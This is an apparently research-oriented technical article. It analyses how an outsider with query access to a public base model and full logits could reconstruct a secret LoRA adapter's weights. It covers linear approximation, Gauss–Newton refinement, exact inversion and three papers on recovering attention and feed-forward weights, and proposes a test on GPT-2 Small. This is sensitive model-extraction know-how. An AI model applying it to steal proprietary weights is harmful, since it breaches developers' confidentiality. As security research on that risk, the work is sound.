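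### How each nonlinearity causes bias and loses information

A ReLU neuron can make the linear approximation wrong or hide the adapter's change entirely, depending on the size of the change. Suppose the neuron's input is −0.1 in the base model and the adapter adds 0.3. The output rises from 0 to 0.2, but the slope at −0.1 is zero, so the linear formula predicts no change. If the adapter adds only 0.05, the neuron stays off and the prompt gives no information about the change.

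The bound with K doesn't apply at the corner of a ReLU, where the slope jumps. On a prompt near the corner, the error can be as large as the change itself. But a small update moves few prompts across the corner. Suppose the adapter adds δ > 0 to the neuron's input, and the base inputs are spread evenly around zero with density p across prompts. Then only prompts with base inputs between −δ and 0 have an error, and the average error over all prompts is pδ²/2. Halving the update therefore still quarters the average error.

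SiLU replaces the corner with a smooth curve, but it isn't one-to-one. It gives about −0.269 at both −1 and −1.6, so even a perfect measurement of one neuron's output wouldn't determine its input. SiLU therefore fails the condition that Sarangi and colleagues need for their layer-by-layer inversion.

In attention, the linear approximation fails because the softmax saturates. If two tokens' scores differ by 4, the softmax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.982. An adapter that reduces the difference to zero lowers this weight to 0.5. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0177, so the linear formula gives a change of −27.3 in the score difference, when the actual change is −4. This estimate is almost seven times too large, unlike the one in the tanh example, which was too small.

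An adapter that increases an already large difference between two attention scores may not change the output. Increasing the difference from 8 to 9 changes the larger attention weight from 0.99966 to 0.99988. If the model stores attention weights in BF16, where neighbouring values just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, both round to exactly 1. The change would be detectable on a prompt where the two scores are closer.

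For RMSNorm, the error in the linear approximation depends on the size and direction of the adapter's contribution relative to the residual stream. Suppose the adapter adds a perpendicular vector k times as long as the stream. After normalisation, the perpendicular part is k/√(1 + k²) of the total length, while the linear approximation gives k. These differ by about 0.5 per cent when k = 0.1, but are 0.707 and 1 when k = 1. If the adapter adds a vector that points the same way as the stream, the normalised result doesn't change. For an adapter contribution of fixed size, a longer residual stream makes the response more linear but also weaker.

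### How closely LoRA follows its linear approximation

Researchers have mostly studied linearised fine-tuning to predict or explain training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that training often behaved roughly linearly when they phrased each task as filling in a missing word. Zheng and Proutiere, who rely on the linear approximation, warn that small weight changes in large language models can alter the loss considerably.

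Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging figures for an outsider in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*. They trained LoRA adapters on combinations of three language tasks and measured how far the adapters' parameters moved from their starting values. The distance was 0.16 per cent of the size of all the base model's weights for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 0.12 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. The error of the first-order formula was below 1 per cent for Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion parameters, and below 3 per cent for QLoRA, which compresses the base weights to 4 bits.

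These percentages measure the error relative to the whole output, but the outsider is trying to explain only the change from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves an output from 10 to 10.2 and the formula misses by 0.1, the error is about 1 per cent of the output but half of the change. However, Li and colleagues linearised in the factors B and A separately, which also drops the product of their changes. An outsider who works with ΔW avoids that error, so their linear formula could be more accurate.

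*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors of about 2 per cent, again relative to the output. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) used the same approach to estimate the losses of fine-tuned models to within 1 per cent. Losses are a weaker test because they average over many examples, so errors on individual outputs can cancel.

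In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) compared the actual change in a logit with the predicted change, which is closer to what an outsider needs. For each of 100 factual prompts, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to parameters in layer 10 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then moved those parameters a fixed distance along it. They fitted a line to the results. Its slope would be 1 if the predictions were perfect, and R² is the share of the variation it explains.

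| Distance moved | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A 4096×4096 matrix with weights of about 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82, so a distance of 0.1 would be only roughly 0.12 per cent of it. But these steps follow the direction that changes the logit fastest. A trained adapter also changes the weights in other directions, so it should stay close to linear over a larger distance. Chang and colleagues didn't test LoRA, so the distance at which a real adapter stops behaving linearly is unknown.

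Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA on the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base. They trained a model and its linearised counterpart separately, then measured the distance between their outputs. On a sentiment task, a strong penalty on moving away from the original weights cut the parameter change from 2.52 to 0.29, but the gap between the two models' outputs fell only from 2.79 to 1.71.

If that gap came entirely from second-order terms, it should have shrunk by a factor of about 74, the square of the reduction in the parameter change. It shrank by a factor of 1.6, so most of what remained probably has another cause, such as the two training runs ending at different weights. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the gap also contains a part that stays positive when the network has no curvature. Their numbers are therefore weak evidence of how well an outsider could linearise one particular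 ΔW.

An outsider could measure how large the linear approximation's bias is for typical adapters without querying the service. They could train their own adapters on the public base model, for tasks like the developer's, and compare each adapter's exact output differences with the first-order prediction. This would not measure the bias for the secret adapter.

### Refining a candidate with the full network

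Because the base model is public, the outsider can also correct the bias. They can add a candidate adapter to the base model, run the combined model in full and measure how far its logits are from the service's. The standard way to improve the candidate is the Gauss–Newton method.

Let θ hold the candidate's factors, let e_z be the service's logits minus the candidate's on all the prompts, and let J_θ be the matrix of derivatives of the candidate's logits with respect to θ. The method finds the step p that minimises

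|e_z − J_θ p|²

and replaces θ with θ + p. The outsider then computes the logits and derivatives again at the new candidate and repeats. Each round is a linear approximation, but around the latest candidate instead of around the base model. No round needs new queries.

In the tanh example with δ = 1, the first step from zero gives the linear estimate, 0.482. The next three give 0.815, 0.971 and 0.9992.

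The remainder formula explains this acceleration. Suppose that the outputs are exact, the outsider knows the adapter's rank, and they have fixed an 8×8 part of A so that each update has only one pair of factors. Let e be the candidate's error in θ, and let L bound how quickly J_θ changes as θ changes. The linear approximation around the candidate omits at most ½L|e|² of the logits. Solving the linear equations magnifies this by at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of J_θ, so the next error satisfies

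|e_new| ≤ L|e|²/(2σ)

Near the solution, each error is thus proportional to the square of the last. A starting error below 2σ/(3L) guarantees convergence, where σ is now the smallest singular value at the true adapter. A weak direction in the weights makes σ small, so the starting point must be closer to the solution and the data must be more accurate. If σ is zero, this bound no longer guarantees convergence.

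With noise or a wrong rank, even the best candidate leaves an error in the logits, which changes the condition for convergence. Gauss–Newton omits the product of that error with the network's second derivatives. It still converges from a close enough start if this product is smaller than σ², but more slowly.

A poor starting point can make the calculation fail after one step. If the base value in the tanh example is 5 and the true update is −4, the output falls from 0.9999 to 0.7616. Dividing that drop by the tiny slope at 5 gives a first step of about −1,312. At that point tanh is flat to machine precision, so the next step would require dividing by zero. Limiting the length of each step prevents this failure.

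Short steps don't help when reducing the error leads away from the correct adapter. Suppose a SiLU neuron has an input of −2 in the base model and the adapter raises it to about 0.74, where the output is 0.5. The slope at −2 is negative, so a small step reduces the error only if it makes the input more negative. The output then rises towards zero but never reaches 0.5. With many prompts, the error can have a local minimum at a wrong adapter for similar reasons. The error there can even be zero, as with the 2×2 update and its transpose, which fitted the same three observations.

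The linear solution from the earlier calculation is a natural starting point. Starting with both factors at zero would fail, because the product of two small changes has no first-order effect, so J_θ would be zero. The outsider can also start from several candidates and test the results on new prompts.

The refinement is expensive. For a layer that acts once per input, Zheng and Proutiere write the matrix J^TJ for the full update as

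Σᵢ (hᵢhᵢᵀ) ⊗ (GᵢGᵢᵀ)

where the columns of Gᵢ are the gradients of the outputs on input i. In the running example this matrix has more than 16 million rows and columns. Working with the factors makes the calculation about as large as the local identifiability test, but the outsider has to repeat it for every candidate.

### One case that needs no approximation

For one location, the outsider can avoid the linear approximation altogether. Suppose that the only adapter is on the down matrix of the last block, which turns that block's neuron values into its final contribution to the residual stream. Only RMSNorm and the unembedding come afterwards. Four quantities describe what happens at the last token of a prompt x:

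- u(x) is the vector of neuron values that enters the down matrix.
- y(x) is the residual stream that would enter the final RMSNorm in the base model.
- n(x) is the normalised vector in the adapted model.
- c(x) is the number by which RMSNorm divides in the adapted model.

The outsider can compute u(x) and y(x), because no earlier weight has changed. The adapted model normalises y(x) + ΔWu(x), so

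c(x) n(x) = y(x) + ΔW u(x)

Let E be the unembedding matrix with RMSNorm's fixed learned scales multiplied into its columns. The full logits are z(x) = En(x). If E has full column rank, which the outsider can check on the public weights, they can calculate n(x) exactly:

n(x) = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ z(x)

If E were secret, the outsider could find n(x) only up to a rotation or reflection. Khilar points out that no statistic of the logits can remove this ambiguity.

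The only unknowns left in the equation are ΔW and the number c(x), and the equation is linear in both, however large the update is. One prompt isn't enough to find c(x), since every positive value is consistent with some ΔW. But because ΔW has low rank, the outsider can find c(x) by combining prompts.

With a rank-r update, the vectors ΔWu(x) for r + 1 prompts are linearly dependent. Some weights wᵢ, not all zero, therefore satisfy Σᵢ wᵢΔWu(xᵢ) = 0. Multiplying each prompt's equation by its wᵢ and adding them up removes the update:

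Σᵢ wᵢcᵢnᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

The outsider can solve the linear equation Σᵢ pᵢnᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ for the numbers pᵢ and wᵢ, then calculate cᵢ = pᵢ/wᵢ. A rank-8 adapter requires nine prompts. Their 18 vectors nᵢ and yᵢ normally span 17 dimensions, so they satisfy exactly one such relation, apart from an overall factor that cancels in the ratios.

A rank-one case fits in three dimensions. Let two prompts have

y₁ = (1, 0, 4) and y₂ = (1, 3, 5)

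and let the logits reveal

n₁ = (1/3, 1/3, 5/3) and n₂ = (0.2, 1, 1.4)

The only relation is 6n₁ − 5n₂ = 2y₁ − y₂, and both sides equal (1, −3, 3). So the scales are c₁ = 6/2 = 3 and c₂ = 5/1 = 5. Subtracting yᵢ from cᵢnᵢ gives ΔWu₁ = (0, 1, 1) and ΔWu₂ = (0, 2, 2). If u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), these are the columns of ΔW.

The same calculation gives the adapter's rank, which stacked output differences generally don't reveal for inner layers. With r prompts or fewer, the vectors nᵢ and yᵢ normally satisfy no relation, so the first relation appears at r + 1 prompts. In practice, the noise has to be well below the adapter's contribution. If ΔWu is tiny, each yᵢ is almost parallel to its nᵢ, and these near-relations can hide the true one.

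As with the last layer's output projection, each prompt shows the update's effect on only one vector. Recovering the whole update therefore takes at least as many prompts as the matrix has input dimensions, which is 14,336 for the down matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The outsider can't recover the update's effect on any dimension that no prompt reaches. If the outsider sees log-probabilities instead of full logits, each query adds one unknown constant. The outsider can solve for this constant too, unless a combination of E's columns gives every token the same score.

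The method breaks if the adapter is on the down matrix one block earlier. The outsider can still compute the neuron values that enter the adapted matrix, and they can still calculate n(x) from the logits. But they can no longer compute y(x), the part of the final stream that doesn't depend on the adapter. The last block now reads an altered residual stream, so its own contribution depends on ΔW too. If v_t is the altered stream at position t, and T is the last position, the equation becomes

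c(x) n(x) = v_T + G(v₁, …, v_T)

where G is the last block's nonlinear contribution. With a width of 4,096, a prompt of 100 tokens has 409,600 unknown numbers on the right, while the logits supply one vector of 4,096. Low rank still ties those unknowns together, but only through the attention, normalisation and neurons inside G. A one-token prompt leaves only one altered vector, but the normalisation and the neurons still keep the equation from being linear in ΔW.

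## Recovery methods that use the nonlinearity

An observer who knows a nonlinear function can sometimes invert it, or use its curvature to distinguish weights that would give the same outputs in a linear network. Three papers from 2026 do this for single transformer layers. In these papers, the observer can feed any real-valued vectors into the layer and read its raw output, but knows none of its weights.

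### Two tokens turn the softmax into a sigmoid

Bhattamishra and colleagues study one attention head, without position encoding, whose output is a single number. If the last token has activation x, a token with activation y gets the score yᵀWx, where W combines the query and key matrices. Each token contributes yᵀv multiplied by its attention weight, where the vector v combines the value and output weights.

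On a one-token input the attention weight is always one, so the output is xᵀv, and d such inputs give all d entries of v. The observer then sends two tokens, x + u followed by x. Their scores differ by uᵀWx, and a softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of the difference. The first token therefore has the attention weight

p = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵀWx))

and the head outputs

f = xᵀv + p·uᵀv

The observer knows everything here except p, so they can solve for it as long as uᵀv isn't zero. Inverting the sigmoid then gives

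uᵀWx = ln(p/(1 − p))

This equation is linear in W and exact, however large the entries of W are.

We can check this by hand with the usual matrix W = [[0.3, −0.1], [0.6, −0.2]], v = (1, 1), x = (1, 2) and u = (1, 0). The head outputs 3.525. Subtracting xᵀv = 3 and dividing by uᵀv = 1 gives p = 0.525, and ln(0.525/0.475) is 0.1, which matches uᵀWx.

Measuring W entry by entry takes d² two-token queries. If u and x are random normal vectors, each query gives the kind of rank-one measurement that Cai and Zhang's matrix-sensing theorem covers, and a number of queries proportional to r × d is enough to recover W if it has rank r. The rank of W is at most the head width, which is 128 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

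Knowing the base model would lower the rank of the matrix the observer has to recover. The observer could subtract uᵀW₀x, where W₀ is the base model's combined matrix, and keep only the effect of the change. A rank-8 adapter on the query matrix produces a change of rank at most 8 in the combined matrix, and rank-8 adapters on both the query and key matrices produce a change of rank at most 16. At the rate in Cai and Zhang's simulations, going from rank 128 to rank 8 cuts the number of measurements needed from 2.6 million to 163,840.

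The logarithm makes the method sensitive to errors when p is close to 0 or 1. It multiplies a small error in p by 4 at p = 0.5, but by about 1,000 at p = 0.999. Bhattamishra and colleagues keep this factor below 5 by shrinking the inputs until uᵀWx lies between −0.5 and 0.5. They prove that the observer can then tolerate some error in every output, but the tolerated error can be very small. Suppose d = 4,096, W has a Frobenius norm of at most 10, and v has length at most 1 and no nonzero entry smaller than 0.01. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in W, the proof requires outputs accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Less accurate outputs might still work. The guarantee covers only the version with d² queries, not the low-rank one.

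The observer can recover entries of W even if they learn only whether the output is positive. They vary the inputs until the output changes sign, and the point where it changes determines one entry. The method requires that no entry of v is close to zero, and it leaves the length of v unknown.

With several heads, the output is a sum of such terms, which the observer can't invert with one logarithm. The outputs may not determine the weights uniquely either. If two heads have the same W, they always assign the same attention weights, so the output depends only on the sum of their vectors v. For example, one head with 0.3v and another with 0.7v compute the same function as two heads with 0.5v each. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the weights are unique, apart from the order of the heads, when the heads act on mutually perpendicular subspaces, but training doesn't enforce this condition.

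### Repeated tokens separate the heads

Kim and Kim remove the condition on subspaces by redefining what must be recovered. They merge all heads with the same W, add their vectors v, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. They call the result the canonical representation and prove that two models have the same one exactly when their outputs agree on every three-token input. In this simplified layer, the outputs therefore determine everything about the combined weights except what merging and dropping heads discards.

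To find the canonical representation, the observer sends one token x + u followed by m copies of x. In head h, the first token competes with m equal scores, so its attention weight is ρₕ/(m + ρₕ), where ρₕ = e^(uᵀWₕx). After subtracting the output for x alone, the observer has

R(m) = Σₕ cₕρₕ/(m + ρₕ)

where cₕ = uᵀvₕ. This is a rational function of m, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. It has one pole for each head, at m = −ρₕ, where the denominator is zero. Nobody can send a negative number of tokens, but with H heads the values of R at m = 1, 2, …, 2H determine the whole function, including its poles.

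For example, suppose that two heads give the differences 7/6, 5/6, 13/20 and 8/15 for one to four copies. The only function of this form that fits is

R(m) = (3m + 4)/((m + 1)(m + 2)) = 1/(m + 1) + 2/(m + 2)

The poles at −1 and −2 give ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 2. Their logarithms, 0 and 0.693, are the values of uᵀWₕx in the two heads. The single-head method can't separate them, because it uses only the sum.

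Each calculation returns the heads in no particular order, so the observer also has to match them between different choices of u. They do this by repeating the calculation with the sum of two directions, because each head's score for the sum equals the sum of its scores for the two directions. If one direction gives the scores 0 and 0.7, another gives 0.2 and 0.5, and the summed direction gives 0.2 and 1.2, then one head has the scores 0 and 0.2 and the other has 0.7 and 0.5.

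The full method takes exactly

4Hd² − 2H + 1

queries of at most 2H + 1 tokens. With 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries, or roughly four for each unknown number. In an appendix, Kim and Kim reduce this to a multiple of Hrd when every Wₕ has rank at most r, again using matrix sensing. At the rate from Cai and Zhang's simulations, this version would take about 671 million queries for heads of rank 128. If a known base left only changes of rank 8 to find, it would take about 42 million. Even this treats the heads as unrelated, although a LoRA adapter on the query matrix uses the same factor A in all of them.

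Small errors in the measured outputs can cause very large errors in the recovered weights. Kim and Kim prove that, if the output error is small enough, the weight error is at most a constant times the output error, but the constant depends on the model and has no general upper limit. They show the latter with two heads that nearly cancel. If every token is a single number between −1 and 1, and the heads have weights W of 0 and 0.001 and values v of 1 and −1, the output never exceeds 0.001 in size. The same is true for weights of 1 and 1.001. An observer whose measurements may be off by 0.001 could therefore measure zero every time in both cases and be unable to tell them apart.

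Their experiments on randomly generated models had the same difficulty. With outputs and calculations accurate to 180 digits, the method recovered every head in every run, up to a width of 128 and 8 heads, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Rounding only the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits, made most of the larger cases fail. At a width of 3, errors stayed below 0.01 in 99 of 100 runs with two heads, in one run with four heads, and in none with eight. At a width of 8 with four heads, no run had errors that low. Most large models use BF16 numbers, which are far less precise than 64-bit ones.

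### Curvature reveals the neurons' weights

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, study a feed-forward block without a gate:

g(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The activation function φ is SiLU or GELU, which are similar smooth functions. The observer chooses the block's input vector x and sees the whole output vector. They know the block's dimensions and activation function but none of its weights.

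The first derivatives of g mix W₁ and W₂. The second derivatives have a more useful structure. For the k-th output, they form the matrix

Σⱼ W₂,ₖⱼ φ″(wⱼᵀx + b₁,ⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j. Each neuron contributes the rank-one matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ to every output. Only the amount differs from one output to another, so the observer sees several mixtures of the same components.

Several mixtures can determine components that a single one can't. Take two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), and suppose that two outputs have the second-derivative matrices

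[[2, 1], [1, 1]] and [[3, 1], [1, 1]]

The first matrix alone does not determine the directions, because it also equals half of (2, 1)(2, 1)ᵀ plus half of (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ. Subtracting the first matrix from the second leaves [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which has rank one and gives the direction (1, 0). Subtracting this difference from the first matrix leaves [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which gives the direction (1, 1). No other combination of the two matrices has rank one, except multiples of these two results. The second derivatives do not determine the sign of a direction or the order of the neurons.

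Hasan and Vassilev tested this on small image transformers with 64 inputs and 128 neurons per block. They estimated the second derivatives from outputs at nearby inputs, using 8,193 queries around a single point. Every query returned all 64 outputs, so they could calculate any number of mixtures from the same data, and they used 16. They then searched numerically for 128 directions that reproduced all the mixtures.

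The average alignment between true and recovered directions was 0.9187 for GELU and 0.9402 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect. Alignment exceeded 0.90 for 86.7 per cent of the directions with GELU and 91.1 per cent with SiLU. Using exact second derivatives for one GELU model raised its average only from 0.9201 to 0.9341, so most of the remaining error came from the search, not the measurements.

The search could fit the observations well without finding the right weights. With four mixtures, there were only 8,320 independent equations for 8,576 unknowns, and the search could reproduce the second derivatives well without bringing any direction above 0.90. With eight mixtures, all six trained models passed a numerical test of local identifiability, but recovery was still incomplete because the equations were nearly redundant. Using sixteen mixtures made the problem much more stable.

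Hasan and Vassilev also used the recovered directions to build a copy of the block. They kept the directions fixed, fitted the rest of the block on 12,000 further queries, and put the copy into the original classifier. The changed classifier agreed with the original on 92.81 per cent of test images for GELU and 94.97 per cent for SiLU. This is much easier than copying the whole classifier, because everything outside the block was unchanged. We also can't tell how much the recovered directions contributed to the agreement without a comparison fit that uses random directions.

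Rounding and noise stopped the method only until the observer increased the distance between inputs. In one GELU model, rounding outputs to four decimal places reduced the alignment from 0.92 to 0.3255, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 reduced it to 0.3295. Estimating a second derivative means dividing by the square of the distance between inputs, so a distance of 0.01 multiplies output errors by about 10,000. A distance of 0.3 multiplies them by only about 11, and using it restored the alignment to 0.9188 with rounding and 0.9081 with noise. Too large a distance would also make the estimate inaccurate, because the curvature changes between the inputs.

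### What changes inside a language model

Restricting the inputs to tokens affects some methods more than others. The sigmoid equation needs only two different activations that the outsider can compute. If two tokens have activations x₁ and x₂, then u is x₁ − x₂. The local identifiability test then replaces the theorem about random measurements. The curvature method depends on inputs that lie very close together, and the outsider can't control that spacing with text.

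An outsider can easily repeat a token, but the copies don't stay identical inside a language model. Rotary encoding makes their attention scores depend on position, so the simple formula in m fails. In deeper layers their activations differ too, because each copy has attended to a different number of earlier tokens. An outsider with full logits also has less need for this method. Kim and Kim had to separate the heads because their observer saw only one number per query. The outsider sees thousands, and already knows from the base model how each head writes to the residual stream.

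Bhattamishra and colleagues protect against noise by making the inputs small, which keeps the sigmoid away from its flat ends. RMSNorm undoes this scaling before the vectors reach the attention block, so the outsider would instead have to look for pairs of tokens whose scores are already close. Normalisation also adds its own second derivatives, which Hasan and Vassilev avoid by choosing the vector after normalisation, as it enters the block.

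The layers above the adapter are a larger obstacle. For a single ReLU block after the attention head, Bhattamishra and colleagues subtract the output for the input −X from the output for X. The attention weights are the same for both inputs, and since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the block becomes linear. Kim and Kim use the same subtraction with several heads. The identity also holds for SiLU and GELU. However, text inputs can't be negated, and the subtraction doesn't make a gated block linear.

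Gates complicate the curvature method as well, and Hasan and Vassilev leave them to future work. If a neuron has gate weights a and up weights b, it computes φ(aᵀx)·bᵀx, and its second derivatives are

φ″(aᵀx)(bᵀx)·aaᵀ + φ′(aᵀx)(abᵀ + baᵀ)

Each neuron now contributes a mixture of two directions, and the mixture itself changes with x.

Knowing the base weights reduces the number of unknowns in the curvature problem. A rank-8 adapter on the 128×64 matrix W₁ can change the weights of all 128 neurons only within the same eight-dimensional subspace. It has 8 × (128 + 64 − 8) = 1,472 degrees of freedom, compared with 8,192 entries in the full matrix. The outsider could also start the search at the base weights, which are probably close to the answer. But they would need far more accuracy than the published experiments achieved. Even an alignment of 0.99 means an error of 14 per cent of a direction's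 length. If the adapter changes a neuron's weights by 5 per cent, that error is almost three times the change.

### Reading attention weights through later layers

The sigmoid equation still holds in the middle of a deep network for one kind of adapter. Suppose the developer has adapted only the query projection of one layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the outsider sends a two-token prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations match the base model's in every layer. At the second token, each of the layer's 32 heads has the base model's keys and values, so the adapter can change only how much each head attends to the first token.

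Call these attention weights p₁, …, p₃₂. Everything above them belongs to the base model, so the second token's logits are

z = G(p₁, …, p₃₂)

where the outsider can compute the function G for each prompt. The final normalisation fixes the length of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so the logits contain up to 4,095 independent numbers, far more than the 32 unknowns. If the derivatives of G with respect to the 32 attention weights are linearly independent, the logits determine those weights locally. Inverting the sigmoid then gives

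ln(pₕ/(1 − pₕ)) = kₕᵀ(W₀ + ΔW)x

Here W₀ is the query matrix and x is the second token's activation entering it. The vector kₕ is the difference between the two tokens' keys in head h, after rotary encoding and scaling, with zeros in the other heads' entries. The outsider knows x and kₕ, so each prompt gives 32 equations that are linear in ΔW, however large ΔW is and however many layers lie above it.

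Recovering all of ΔW still takes at least 4,096 prompts, because the values of x must span the input space. With 4,096 prompts, there would be 131,072 equations for 65,472 degrees of freedom. The same argument applies to an adapter on the key projection. If the developer adapted the query projections in all 32 layers, the adapters would act through 1,024 attention weights per prompt, which is still fewer than the logits can determine by this count.

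Other adapters affect more numbers. The table gives the count for a single adapted matrix and the shortest prompt on which it has an effect.

| Adapted matrix | Tokens in the prompt | Numbers the adapter can change |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key projection | 2 | 32 |
| Value projection | 1 | 1,024 |
| Attention output or down matrix | 1 | 4,096 |
| Gate or up matrix | 1 | 14,336 |

When there are more than 4,095 changes to determine, one prompt isn't enough, and the outsider has to combine prompts using the adapter's low rank. This already worked for the down matrix of the last block, where the outsider recovered the unknown scales from nine prompts. With a gate matrix in a middle layer, each prompt leaves more than 10,000 numbers undetermined until the outsider knows the eight directions in which the adapter writes.

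These counts don't guarantee a stable calculation. If the head from the first worked example feeds a later layer that returns tanh(f/10), the exact output is 0.3386. Inverting the tanh and the sigmoid gives the correct score difference, 0.100, but rounding the output to 0.339 changes the result to 0.119. In a real model, many heads also give nearly all their attention to the first token, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Massive activations can also make the normalised activations of different first tokens nearly identical. Short prompts then provide little information about most input directions.

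A service may not allow such short prompts, because chat services usually add tokens such as role markers and instructions. With T tokens, a single query adapter can change 32 × T(T − 1)/2 independent attention weights. That is 3,840 for 16 tokens and 4,352 for 17, which is more than one set of logits can determine without the low-rank constraint. If the added instructions are secret, the outsider also can't compute x or G.

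### A direct test

Bhattamishra and colleagues give proofs, Kim and Kim recover randomly generated attention layers, and Hasan and Vassilev query a block directly. None of these three papers compares an inner LoRA adapter's true weights with weights recovered from final outputs alone, and neither does *StolenLoRA*.

Researchers could make this comparison on a small public model such as GPT-2 Small, training the secret adapters themselves so that they know each ΔW. A rank-8 adapter on one of the model's matrices is small enough for researchers to run the local identifiability test and attempt recovery repeatedly. The solver would receive the base model, the adapter's location and rank, and full logits in 64-bit precision on ordinary token prompts, but no internal activations.

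The main result would be the size of the error in ΔW divided by the size of ΔW. Guessing zero scores 1, so a method has to score clearly below 1. The researchers should also report the error separately for directions that the prompts excite strongly and weakly, since a good average could hide a complete failure in the weak ones. Two comparisons would help interpret the score: an adapter trained on the same data with a different random seed, and a functional copy trained to match the same logits. If the copy predicts new outputs as well as the recovered adapter but its ΔW is far from the true one, matching behaviour has not recovered the weights.

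Trying different starting points can distinguish some of the possible causes of a failed recovery. If the solver succeeds from a point near the true adapter but gets stuck with a large output error from other points, the search is the problem. If it matches every logit with a different ΔW, researchers can compare the recovered adapter with the true one on new prompts. Different outputs would mean the original prompts were insufficient. Identical outputs on a wide range of prompts, including ones chosen to separate the two adapters, would suggest a symmetry.

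The experiment should include a query projection and a feed-forward matrix in the same middle layer because, based on the counts, the query adapter should be easier to recover. The researchers could then add more realistic conditions one at a time, such as rounding to BF16, returning only the top 20 log-probabilities, hiding the rank and adapting more layers.
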